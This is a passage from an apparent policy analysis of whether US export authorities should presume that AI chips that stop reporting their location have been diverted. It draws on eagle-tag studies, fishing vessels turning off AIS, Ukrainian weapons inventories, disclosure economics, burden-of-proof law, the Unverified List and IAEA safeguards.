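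The gamekeepers had a point about responsibility, because the national figures don't show who killed a missing eagle, even though a baseline of three innocent stops in 41 makes it likely that someone did. The Scottish Government's *Golden eagle deaths* describes measures for the whole sector and stronger legal protection for birds of prey, a response that fits the evidence better. BIS would be in a somewhat better position with a missing chip, because the license names a company that is supposed to have it.

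Post-mortems on 28 tagged birds of prey in Scotland found no harness injuries, which is evidence against another possible objection, that the tags themselves killed the birds. Harnesses had injured four of a group of 18 red kites in England, but Whitfield and Fielding attribute this to a lapse in fitting. A bird that died from its harness would also normally have left a transmitting tag for searchers to find.

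### Fishing vessels that turn off their transmitters

Many ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which began as a way to avoid collisions. A captain can switch the transmitter off, but a ship can also seem to disappear because too many signals overlap or no satellite is in range. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to separate the two in 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. They counted a gap as deliberate only if it met four conditions:

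1. The vessel was more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded waters and from the zone where satellites take over from receivers on land.
2. Satellites normally picked up more than 10 messages a day from each vessel in that area.
3. The gap lasted at least 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies too much for shorter gaps to mean anything.
4. Receivers had picked up at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap.

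The fourth condition is particularly useful because it shows that the transmitter was working and its signal was being received just before the silence began. Together, the conditions exclude most cases in which silence is hard to interpret. They also exclude vessels that turned off their transmitters near the coast, even if the captain did so to hide wrongdoing.

The team checked the method against gaps it had labeled using data from exactEarth, another satellite operator. The method wrongly flagged 3.72 percent of the innocent gaps, and 86 percent of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. A flagged gap therefore had a 14 percent chance of being innocent, and mistaking the 3.72 percent for that chance would be the prosecutor's fallacy. The team chose its thresholds using a score that penalizes false alarms more than missed cases. The published score implies that the method found only about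 half of the deliberate gaps.

The 86 percent figure also depends on the prior, as in the chip example. The published rates imply that about a third of the gaps in the test data were deliberate. If only 5 percent had been deliberate, the same method would have been right about 40 percent of the time when it flagged a gap.

The method found 55,368 suspected disabling events in the whole dataset. More than 40 percent of the fishing vessels in the waters studied had at least one, and the gaps covered between 3 and 6 percent of the fleet's time at sea, depending on how the researchers treated gaps longer than two weeks.

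To find out why captains switched off their trackers, Welch and colleagues compared where vessels disappeared with where they fished without disappearing. Across the whole fleet, the best predictor of a disappearance was the presence of loitering refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on fish at sea and are sometimes used to sell an illegal catch. Vessels also often disappeared near the edges of national fishing zones. Waters in and around zones claimed by two countries accounted for twice as large a share of disabling events as of fishing activity.

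But many of the likely motives were lawful. Tuna boats often stopped transmitting in areas with pirates. Trawlers tended to stop over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the grounds from competitors. One of the four main hot spots was off Alaska, in one of the most closely managed fisheries in the world. American trawlers there carry a separate government tracking system that they can't legally turn off, so the authorities could still see them after they disappeared from public view.

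The study describes a few confirmed cases. The *Oyang 77* switched off its transmitter nine times beside Argentina's fishing zone before the coast guard caught it and authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside it. Another vessel's main transmitter was off, but one on its fishing gear was still running and revealed that the vessel had met a cargo ship. The captain had hidden the meeting, but the vessel's flag state confirmed that the two ships had transferred fish and that both had permission to do so.

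Welch and colleagues say they can't confirm which events were illegal, because the rules on AIS depend on the region and the vessel's size and flag country. Later researchers have used the gaps in AIS signals to estimate how much overlap between fishing vessels and 14 species of ocean predators goes unseen, which doesn't require deciding whether any gap was illegal.

The main chip example used a guess that 11 percent of the silent chips were disconnected deliberately but lawfully. The ship study doesn't provide a figure to replace that guess, but it suggests that the share could be much larger where owners have commercial or security reasons to hide.

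### Overdue weapons inventories in Ukraine

The third case concerns missing paperwork instead of a missing signal. The US Defense Department (DoD) keeps a list of weapons that need extra monitoring after it sends them abroad, including Stinger and Javelin missiles, their launchers, and night vision devices. Someone must check each item's serial number within 90 days of delivery and every year after that. The database marks an item "delinquent," meaning overdue, if it has no record of a check by the deadline.

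The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that by June 2023, items worth $1.005 billion were overdue for inventory, or 59 percent of the $1.699 billion total. The auditors wrote that high overdue rates may increase the risk of theft or diversion, but that determining whether any diversion had occurred was beyond the scope of their work. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the department "can't account for" more than $1 billion worth of weapons, which many readers would take to mean the weapons were missing.

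The audit has no baseline from a peacetime country, but it gives many innocent reasons for a missed deadline. The American embassy had closed when Russia invaded in 2022. In March 2023, one American official and three local employees were handling the checks at the supply hubs outside Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had ten barcode scanners, none at the front, and reported the number of missiles fired but not their serial numbers. A missile that had already been fired could therefore stay on the active list and become overdue.

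Some of the problems were in the US government's own records. In March 2022, the Army emailed a list of serial numbers to the database team, which overlooked the message for 14 months. The auditors sampled 174 recently added items and found that 73 had the wrong date for their next check, so an item could appear overdue when it wasn't, or appear up to date when it was overdue.

The auditors also looked separately at reusable equipment, which should still have existed after use. Soldiers can reuse a Stinger's gripstock, for example, after firing the missile. From the items added before October 2022, the auditors drew a random sample of 129 reusable launchers. Neither country's staff had checked any of the 68 Stinger gripstocks, and they had checked only eight of the 61 Javelin launch units. A memo from the Office of Senator Vance (2024) stressed this result, which is more worrying than the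 headline figure because normal use wouldn't explain a missing launcher. But the auditors didn't look for the 121 unchecked launchers, so the sample measures how many inventories were missed, not how many launchers were stolen.

The Pentagon's policy office objected that the United States could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was following the rules on use, transfer and security. It added that perfectly accurate, up-to-date inventories weren't feasible in a war. The difficulty of keeping inventories in a war explains why the checks were late, but the conclusion that Ukraine was following the rules needs evidence other than the missing checks.

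By May 2024, the share of overdue items had dropped from 60 to 12 percent, even though the total value of the monitored weapons had risen to $2.61 billion. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes much of the improvement to quarterly reports from the Ukrainian forces. American officials used the reports to record items as present and to take fired, lost or destroyed ones off the active list.

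Most of the 2023 backlog was therefore a reporting problem, in that better reporting cleared it. That doesn't prove that nothing was diverted, because a stolen missile reported as fired would also have left the overdue list. Ukrainian forces had also reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up that later turned out to be on hand. These mistakes were harmless, but they show that a signed loss report can be wrong even when the reporter has nothing to gain.

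Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and 91 percent of those had never been inventoried. The auditors judged that many had probably been lost, destroyed or fired before anyone kept proper records. That explanation is plausible for the missiles, which made up more than half of the items, but it is closer to a guess for the launchers and night vision devices.

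### A study BIS could run

A measured baseline would help BIS most. The eagle researchers could compare sudden stops in Scotland with sudden stops in places where killing was rarer, so they didn't need to guess a prior. BIS could compare chips in a high-risk region with the same model in data centers that have little opportunity or reason to divert them. Suppose that 3 percent of chips in the region go silent for thirty days in a year, compared with 1 percent in the other group. If lawful chips fail equally often in both, ordinary failures would explain only one of every three silent chips in the region.

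That condition may not hold, because the region may have worse electricity. In the eagle study, recognizable malfunctions were equally common in Scotland and America, which made it more credible that hidden ones were too. BIS could run a similar check by comparing confirmed repairs and power failures in the two groups. As the ship study shows, BIS should also exclude periods when the verification service was down, and treat a chip that had checked in every day differently from one that had checked in irregularly.

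Location patterns need more adaptation because a licensed chip doesn't roam. Investigators would instead look for patterns in the chips' resellers, owners, installers and export routes. They would compare the resellers of the silent chips with the resellers of all chips, much as Whitfield and Fielding compared the last locations with everywhere the eagles had flown. If one reseller had supplied 5 percent of the chips but 30 percent of those that went silent on separate dates, BIS would have a good reason to investigate that reseller first. It could then repeat Whitfield and Fielding's robustness test by assuming that half of the silences were ordinary failures and checking whether the pattern remained.

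Finally, BIS could pick silent chips at random and try to find them. If it chose 100 and could not find 30, it could estimate that between about 22 and 40 percent of all silent chips were missing from their licensed sites. Some of those might have innocent explanations, such as an undocumented repair, but the estimate would still be far better than any figure now available. The sample should include chips that owners have reported as scrapped, because the 421 Ukrainian items turned out not to be gone. BIS should also check its own deadlines and serial numbers before sending anyone to a data center.

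### Why the published rates don't apply to chips

None of the percentages in these studies can serve as the probability that a silent chip was diverted. The bird and ship methods also depend on a record of normal signals before the silence. Most of the known smuggled chips would never have checked in, so they would have no battery reading, no last location and no 12 hours of good reception on record. The Ukrainian weapons that were never inventoried are a closer match to these chips, but nobody measured how many of those weapons were diverted.

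Chip owners also have more control over the evidence than gamekeepers do. An eagle's tag reports to researchers, so a gamekeeper who kills the bird can destroy the tag but can't easily fake weeks of battery trouble beforehand. A chip's owner runs the server that sends the reports and could fake a plausible history of faults before removing a board. So although sudden silence was the suspicious sign in the eagle study, a chip with a convincing record of faults might also need to be checked.

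Clusters of lost signals are also harder to interpret for chips than for eagle tags. Eagles mostly fly alone, so few innocent causes could explain several tags stopping in the same valley months apart. Neighboring chips share power and network connections, so a single outage can stop many of them from reporting at once. The reseller comparison should therefore use only silences on separate dates.

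Ships that stop transmitting their position usually start again, which gives investigators a second position and a captain to question. A diverted chip probably won't start reporting again. But even a burned-out chip can normally still be shown to an inspector, unlike a missile that has been fired.

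## How a presumption changes behavior in models and experiments

A presumption about silent chips changes how often chips go silent and why, because owners will know the rule and can decide how quickly to reconnect a chip, what records to keep and whether to answer a letter from BIS. The tags on Scotland's golden eagles, by contrast, would have failed just as often if the law had presumed that someone had killed every missing bird. Nobody has measured how a presumption changes chip owners' behavior. The available evidence comes from economic models of people who choose whether to reveal what they know, and from a laboratory experiment.

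Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, show how a rule can reverse what silence implies. In their example, a plaintiff and a defendant both know what a videotape shows, but the judge does not. If everyone expects the defendant to lose unless someone produces the tape, an innocent defendant will produce it, so a missing tape suggests guilt. If everyone expects the plaintiff to lose without the tape, a plaintiff with a good case will produce it and an innocent defendant has no reason to spend money doing so, so a missing tape suggests innocence. Similarly, a Malaysian provider that ignores a letter from BIS reveals a lot if ignoring it means losing, but very little if BIS has to prove diversion anyway.

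### Why honest sellers label their boxes

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box that can hold up to 100. The seller may say nothing or something vague, such as "at least three," but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterward for free. Buyers pay for the number of apples they expect.

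Suppose that every number is equally likely and that buyers at first assume an unlabeled box holds the average, 50 apples.

1. Sellers with more than 50 apples label their boxes to get a better price.
2. Buyers realize that the unlabeled boxes now hold between 0 and 50 apples, so they pay for only 25.
3. Sellers with 25 to 50 apples start labeling too, and buyers cut their offer to about 12.
4. This continues until only sellers with empty boxes gain nothing from a label.

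Economists call this unraveling. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, go through the same steps with students who choose whether to reveal their grades. In Grossman's equilibrium, buyers assume the worst that a statement allows, so a seller who promises "at least six" apples gets the price of six.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result and mentions a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator as one application. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism," and a presumption of diversion would make that attitude official policy. If showing that a chip is in its licensed rack cost nothing and was always possible, every lawful owner would do it, and only the diverted chips would remain unexplained.

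This result relies on the strong assumption that the buyer can tell when the seller is concealing something. Milgrom suggests dropping the assumption by making it uncertain how much the seller knows, but does not pursue the idea. For BIS, the assumption would mean always knowing whether an owner could have reported.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only some of the evidence. The seller then presents the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst item presented. If a provider with ten sites chooses three for inspection, BIS should likewise expect the other seven to be no better than the worst of the three.

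When buyers can't check quality, a seller can offer a warranty instead of a label. Grossman shows that if a seller offers less than a full warranty against breakdowns, buyers will conclude that the seller is trying to mislead them. An owner who can't easily prove where a chip is could similarly offer a deposit that they would lose if the chip turned up in a forbidden country. An honest owner would rarely lose the deposit. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas a thief could take a chip from a careful owner.

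### Hiding among owners who cannot report

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. One reason is that some managers have nothing to report and can't prove it, a case that *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) also analyzes. Investors can't distinguish these managers from those hiding bad news, so the share price after silence is higher than the worst news would justify. Managers with bad enough news therefore stay silent.

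The apple example can show how much cover this provides. Let *u* be the share of sellers who don't know what is in their boxes and cannot prove that they don't know. Sellers who do know will stay silent if they have fewer than *A* apples, the number at which a label and silence bring the same price. If every number of apples is equally likely, Smith's version of the model gives

*A* = 100√*u* / (1 + √*u*)

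*A* is about 9 if 1 percent of sellers don't know what is in their boxes, and about 18 if 5 percent don't. A few uninformed sellers can therefore hide a larger number of informed ones. In the 5 percent case, more than three-quarters of the silent sellers know what is in their boxes.

Lawfully owned chips that are burned out, unpowered or air-gapped also fail to report, which gives smugglers cover. A smuggler cannot truthfully show that a diverted chip is in its licensed rack, so silence protects the smuggler only to the extent that lawful owners also fail to report. A slow reply that confirms a chip's presence but not its location can also provide cover. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a comparable case in which product tests are occasionally inconclusive, so the seller of a bad product can say nothing and pass for a seller whose test was inconclusive.

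BIS can reduce this cover without punishing anyone by finding out which chips were able to report. In another paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye shows that a company withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information. To learn whether a chip was able to report, BIS could use an electricity company's outage records, replies from neighboring chips or an independent log of the check-in service's downtime.

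Later events can also expose someone who withheld information. Jung and Kwon point out that managers may reveal reassuring information only after investors have heard bad news from another source, which shows that the managers had been withholding it. Suppose a provider tells BIS that it has no records for 500 chips that have stopped reporting, and an informant then says that all 500 are in Shenzhen. If the provider then produces records showing that 460 are still in Malaysia, it helps its case on those 460 but shows that its first answer was false.

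Proof also costs money, which gives honest owners a reason to stay silent. Smith's notes cover models by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost. If a label costs as much as ten apples, and every seller knows what is in the box, anyone with fewer than 20 apples will stay silent. Suppose that an unexplained silence costs a chip owner $2,000 in delays. An operator who can get a signed reply for $100 will send one, but one who would have to spend $3,000 to retrieve a burned-out board from a remote site may accept the $2,000 loss. BIS could raise the penalty until both respond, but accepting cheaper proof would achieve the same result at less expense to the honest operator.

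The cost of proof may matter even more when BIS asks repeatedly. Bird, an economist at Tel Aviv University, studies companies that decide over time whether to disclose information while outsiders are unsure what disclosure costs them. The prospect of future decisions makes low-cost companies more likely to disclose and high-cost companies less likely. A small data center might hesitate to answer the first request quickly if BIS would then expect the same speed every time.

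### One prior, several reactions

The probability that a silent chip was diverted depends on how lawful owners and smugglers react to the rule. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 chips have been diverted, and 160 of those have been silent for thirty days or more. If lawful owners face no consequences for silence, 5 percent of their chips might be silent for that long, which gives the earlier probability of about 25 percent.

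A presumption would give lawful owners a reason to set alarms for missed check-ins, reinstall missing agents and declare air-gapped clusters in advance. If that reduced the share of lawful chips with long silences to 1 percent, only 98 would be silent and the posterior probability of diversion would rise to 62 percent. Thirty days of silence would then be much stronger evidence of diversion, even though smugglers had not changed their behavior.

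Smugglers would probably react too. If half of the 160 silent diverted chips instead sent false reports placing them at their licensed sites, 80 would remain silent, and the posterior would fall to about 45 percent. The table adds two more possible reactions, also with invented numbers.

| Reaction to the rule | Diverted chips | Diverted and silent | Lawful and silent | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
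| None | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Lawful owners cut long silences to 1% | 200 | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| The same, and half of the silent diverted chips report falsely | 200 | 80 | 98 | 45% |
| Lawful owners cut long silences to 1%, and diversion halves | 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Lawful owners cut long silences to 1%, and a fifth of lawful sales go to other suppliers | 200 | 160 | 78 | 67% |

The probability that a silent chip was diverted is about 45 percent under both false reporting and a real fall in diversion, so BIS could not tell from the silent chips whether its rule was working. It would have to inspect some of the reporting chips. With false reporting, about 120 of the 9,822 reporting chips would be diverted, compared with 20 of 9,821 if diversion had halved. A random sample of 500 reporting chips would contain, on average, about six diverted chips in the first case and one in the second.

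If lawful buyers leave, the probability that a silent chip was diverted rises to 67 percent, even though smugglers divert as many chips as before. An agency that judged its presumption by how often silent chips turned out to be diverted would count the loss of lawful buyers as an improvement.

Lawful owners will work harder to prevent silences if each one is expensive to explain. A provider with 10,000 lawful chips would have 500 long silences a year at the 5 percent rate and 100 at the 1 percent rate. If explaining each silence cost $2,000, monitoring that cut the rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would save the provider $800,000 a year. If a $50 repair receipt were enough, the same monitoring would save only $20,000, and the provider might prefer to keep filing receipts. A duty to explain that is very easy to meet could therefore produce many explanations without making silences much rarer.

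### Whether people are skeptical enough

Unraveling also depends on people drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

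A hypothetical game shows how too little skepticism rewards silence. Suppose a sender holds a number from 1 to 5 and wants the receiver to guess high, while the receiver wants to guess correctly. A fully skeptical receiver would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing, so every sender with a higher number would reveal it. If the receiver guesses 2.5 instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent. If all the numbers are equally likely, the silent senders' average is 1.5, so the guess is one point too high. A receiver who learned the true number after each round could correct the mistake.

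BIS officials who closed a case because a provider hadn't answered would be making the same mistake as the lenient receivers. A presumption would prevent this by specifying what to conclude from silence. Officials who handle these cases every day may also learn faster than laboratory subjects, but only if they find out how the cases ended. Tracing a random sample of the chips that stopped reporting, as suggested earlier, would give them that feedback.

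The senders in the experiment had information to disclose, so it can't show whether people are too harsh on those who have nothing to send. A presumption could encourage that opposite mistake. *A Theory of Presumptions* (Yablon, 2003) suggests that rules shifting the burden of persuasion seem important partly because they frame the question and make decision-makers focus, or "anchor," on one factor among several. An official who starts from "presumed diverted" may give too little weight to a power failure or the provider's clean record.

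### Who can prove it most cheaply

Hay and Spier propose a way to choose which party should have to produce evidence. What they call the burden of proof is the burden of production, or duty to explain. In their model, the party with the burden presents evidence only when it supports that party's case, and the other party presents nothing. The cheaper arrangement is therefore to put the burden on BIS if

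*P*(diverted) × BIS's cost of proving diversion < *P*(lawful) × the company's cost of proving lawful use

and on the company if the inequality goes the other way.

Suppose BIS would have to spend $50,000 to prove that a chip in Malaysia was diverted, while a cloud operator could spend $500 to show that the chip was still there. If the probability of diversion is 62 percent, the expected cost is $31,000 when BIS has the burden of proof and $190 when the operator has it. The operator should therefore have the burden, as it should at almost any plausible probability of diversion.

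The answer can be different for a reseller. In the earlier example of chips that had never checked in, the probability of diversion was 23 percent. If tracing such a chip through several foreign buyers would cost a reseller $20,000, the expected cost would be $15,400 if the reseller bears the burden of proof and $11,500 if BIS does. But the reseller can cheaply prove who bought the chip from it. A rule could therefore make each company prove the facts it already has on record.

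| Party | Can usually prove cheaply | Would struggle to prove | What a heavy burden could discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | When a chip last checked in and whether the service was down | Where a silent chip is now | Sales to small or new customers |
| Reseller | Who bought the chip and when it was delivered | What the buyer did with it | Trade in spare and used chips |
| Cloud operator | That the chip is in its rack or went for repair | What happened before delivery | Air-gapped clusters and sites with unreliable power |
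| BIS | What the authorization allows and what inspectors saw | Where a chip is if officials can't visit | Other investigations that need the same staff |

Who bears the burden of proof still matters even though each side can demand documents from the other. Hay and Spier count the cost of searching those documents as part of the cost of proof. If BIS had the burden, it might have to search years of maintenance files for one repair record that the operator could find immediately.

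The model assumes that both parties have access to the evidence, know what it contains, and can present it for less than a win is worth. These assumptions often fail in reseller chains. A reseller whose customer has vanished can't trace the chip however much it spends, so its failure to do so is weak evidence of whether it took part in the diversion.

Requiring every company in the chain to explain might not help either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, one party may disclose less when others disclose more. Under some conditions, additional informants leave the recipient worse off. If any one of three companies could pay to trace a chip, each might wait for the others. BIS could avoid this by making one named company responsible after each handover, but that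 company could turn out to be a shell that no longer exists.

With a clearly assigned burden of proof, companies also know which records to keep. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) considers lawsuits in which evidence about a party's care is imperfect and open to distortion by the parties. The ordinary standard of more likely than not can still give people the right incentives to be careful, but it can also lead to inefficient outcomes, depending on what people expect of each other. Telling courts who has the burden helps coordinate those expectations. A chip operator that knew before a failure which repair record BIS would accept could have its technicians produce one.

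### What a heavier burden deters

The cheapest way to allocate the burden of proof may not be the best way to prevent diversion. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats lawsuits as a way to influence what people do before any dispute starts. He finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, placing the burden of proof on the other party maximizes the effect on incentives. For a silent chip, this would put the burden on BIS, whereas the cost comparison put it on the operator. The two models have different aims, and a rule could draw on both by requiring the operator to produce its records first and BIS then to persuade the decision-maker.

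*A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 2000) also includes behavior before the dispute and the cost of lawsuits. Presumptions that strongly favor defendants prevent lawsuits altogether but encourage shirking, where people take less care than they should. Presumptions that strongly favor plaintiffs have the opposite effects, and moderate ones lead to some shirking and some lawsuits. If BIS could almost never win a case over a silent chip, an operator would have less reason to guard its chips or keep them connected. If BIS almost always won, operators would take more care, but BIS would have a reason to bring many more cases, including some against lawful owners.

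Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) examines how strong the evidence should have to be, rather than who should produce it first. Kaplow weighs the harmful acts that liability deters against the lawful activity that people avoid for fear of a mistaken judgment, an effect called chilling. The resulting evidence threshold depends on almost entirely different factors from those behind the "more likely than not" standard. The formula given earlier compared two possible mistakes about a chip that had already stopped reporting, whereas Kaplow's approach also counts decisions that people made long before it stopped.

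Suppose a strict presumption would prevent 50 of the 200 diversions but also stop 500 lawful purchases. Leaving aside the cost of enforcement and penalties, the rule would be worthwhile only if the average diversion did more than ten times as much harm as the loss of a lawful purchase. To make this comparison, BIS would need to know how much diversion had fallen and how many buyers had left, even if it already knew the probability that a silent chip had been diverted.

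Kaplow also notes that requiring stronger proof can sometimes increase the number of innocent people who lose. The chip example shows one way this could happen. If 490 lawful chips were silent under a lenient rule and BIS fined the owners of a quarter of them, about 122 fines would be mistaken. If a harsh rule led lawful owners to reduce their silent chips to 98, BIS could fine the owners of all 98 and still make fewer mistakes. This works only if owners can prevent the silences. A harsh rule would not shorten a month-long power failure, so it would punish more of the people affected.

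Foreign owners may also respond by buying chips from suppliers outside the American rules. The first to switch would probably be those who find it hardest to prove that their chips were not diverted, such as a hospital with an air-gapped cluster or a small cloud company in a region with frequent power cuts. Their replacement chips would not check in with an American designer, so BIS would know less about where AI computing power is. None of the economic models estimates how many buyers would switch, which would depend on the price and quality of the alternatives.

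Whether buyers switch to other chips would also depend on what happens to an owner whose chip goes silent. Few companies would switch to avoid answering an occasional letter. But if 5 percent of a provider's 1,000 lawful chips went silent for long periods each year, it would have 50 silences to explain. If it could document the cause of 40, ten would remain unexplained. If any one of those ten could end its access to future chips, the provider would have a strong reason to buy elsewhere.

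## Rules that already act on a missing answer

BIS already has two rules that apply when information cannot be verified. It keeps a list of foreign companies that it has been unable to check, and since 2025 it has presumed that certain advanced chips are restricted until a source it trusts shows otherwise. Customs officers, nuclear inspectors and fisheries authorities apply comparable rules to cotton, uranium and tuna boats.

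### The Unverified List

The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through an end-use check. The current regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, lets BIS add a party to the list when officials cannot satisfactorily complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control. It gives three examples: the party cannot show what became of the goods, officials cannot find or contact the party, or the host government will not cooperate.

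The first example fits the hypothetical Malaysian provider whose failed board never reached the server maker. If officials visited and the provider couldn't produce the board or prove where it went, BIS could list the provider without a new law. The chip's failure to report wouldn't be enough by itself, because officials must first attempt a check.

Listing a party slows trade with it without banning that trade. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Unverified List*, exporters shipping to a listed party can't use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without an individual license, and must file an electronic record of every export. For goods that need no license, they must also get a signed statement in which the party declares the end use, end user and destination, and agrees to cooperate with checks on any transaction from the previous five years.

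The statement would often be irrelevant for AI chips, because most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia now need a license anyway. The provider would mainly lose access to the exceptions, and licensing officials would presumably also examine its next application more closely.

A mild consequence makes sense because BIS needs little evidence to put a party on the Unverified List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted on Three Entities* explains that BIS may use this list when it has too little evidence for the Entity List, a harsher list whose members generally need a license that BIS often refuses. The regulation sets no standard of proof for adding a party to the Unverified List or removing one.

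To get off the list, a party normally has to pass the check that failed. Mondaq's *Understanding the US Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity List* calls this the most effective route. The party can also send BIS a written request with evidence of its legitimacy, and a senior enforcement official makes the final decision. If the host government prevents the check, BIS may accept another form of verification. A signed reply from a chip could contribute to that verification, but it would show the chip's location without establishing that its owner is honest.

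### Sixty days, then sixty more

For years the list had no timetable for checks, so a government could protect a company by never scheduling one. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's commerce ministry routinely constrained the checks and sometimes gave American officials half a day to complete one.

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued a policy memorandum that set deadlines for checks held up by a host government. If the government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS begins adding the party to the Unverified List. If the inaction lasts another 60 days, BIS begins moving the party to the Entity List, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022). Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* reports that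 for parties already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period started on the day of the memorandum.

A company can face restrictions under this policy even if it is willing to be checked. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* notes that the restrictions escalate whether the company or its government is at fault. But a company that obstructs a check itself can face harsher treatment. In an earlier notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed refusing access, withholding information and supplying false information as grounds for adding a party to the Entity List, and reserved the Unverified List for cases where a check fails for reasons unrelated to the party's cooperation.

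Removing a company from the Entity List is also harder than adding one. The committee that decides has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a later rule. One department can therefore keep a company listed even if the company's government blocked the original check.

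BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. They included the memory-chip maker YMTC, which lawmakers had wanted on the Entity List for months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* reports that BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List that December after verifying them. It moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List because their government still prevented checks. BIS also moved YMTC to the Entity List, but cited the risk that it would divert American goods to other restricted companies. A missed inspection cannot by itself support that accusation about YMTC's conduct.

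The timing suggests that the deadline made governments and companies more willing to permit checks, much as the disclosure models in the last section would predict when silence carries a penalty. The timing doesn't show how many unverified parties are innocent. Companies with nothing to hide had more reason to admit inspectors, and a successful visit establishes that a company is legitimate without tracing everything it has bought.

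Later removals from the Unverified List have come in small batches. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) verified and removed four Chinese parties in December 2023 (BIS, *Removals From the Unverified List*, 2023). It then removed one party each from Canada, China and the United Arab Emirates (BIS, *Removals From the Unverified List*, 2024), and one Saudi and one Chinese party in October 2024 (BIS, *Revisions to the Unverified List*, 2024).

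The 60-day periods are in the memorandum but not in the Unverified List regulation, so BIS can change or ignore them without amending the regulation. Politics can also stall the second step. In 2026, Legis1 reported an eight-month freeze on the Entity List, which critics in both parties took as a sign that trade diplomacy with Beijing had displaced enforcement. A company that expects such a freeze has less reason to speed up an inspection.

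Even when BIS keeps to the timetable, the 120-day process is too slow to stop shipments like those in the Supermicro case, which allegedly took only weeks. Listing a company can make its next purchase harder, and might deter one that wants to keep buying, but it does little harm to a shell company set up for a single order.

### When nuclear inspectors cannot verify

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the agency check that they have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Their agreements follow a model called INFCIRC/153, and paragraph 19 covers cases where the agency cannot verify that no material was diverted.

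Under that paragraph, the agency's governing board may act without proof of diversion if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion." The board may report the country to the United Nations Security Council, and may cut off the agency's assistance or suspend the country's privileges as a member. Before acting, it must consider how much assurance the completed checks provide and give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

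The paragraph allows the board to respond to an inability to verify but does not require it to, and sets no deadline or numerical standard of proof. Governments vote on the outcome, so a country's allies can matter as well as its records. BIS would find it harder to defend such broad discretion over thousands of companies, which would want to know in advance how it intended to treat them.

North Korea's case tested the formula in 1993. The country had told the agency that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but inspectors' samples indicated several operations in different years. The agency asked to visit two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, calling them military sites.

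In February, the board demanded access within a month. North Korea responded in March by announcing it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, the board found that North Korea had broken its agreement and that the agency could not verify that nothing had been diverted, and it reported the matter to the Security Council. The council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June but eventually left, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

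The board had much more evidence than the refusal itself, because the samples had contradicted the declaration before anyone refused a visit. A comparable chip case would be a provider that reported 500 chips in a building with enough electricity for only 200, then refused to let inspectors in. The provider would be giving up its best chance to explain a discrepancy that BIS already knew about.

Iran cut back international monitoring of its nuclear program in stages. In February 2021, it stopped the additional monitoring it had accepted under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, and in June 2022 it removed many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear sites, but they lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran was making. New cameras would not have shown how many it made during the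 gap in monitoring.

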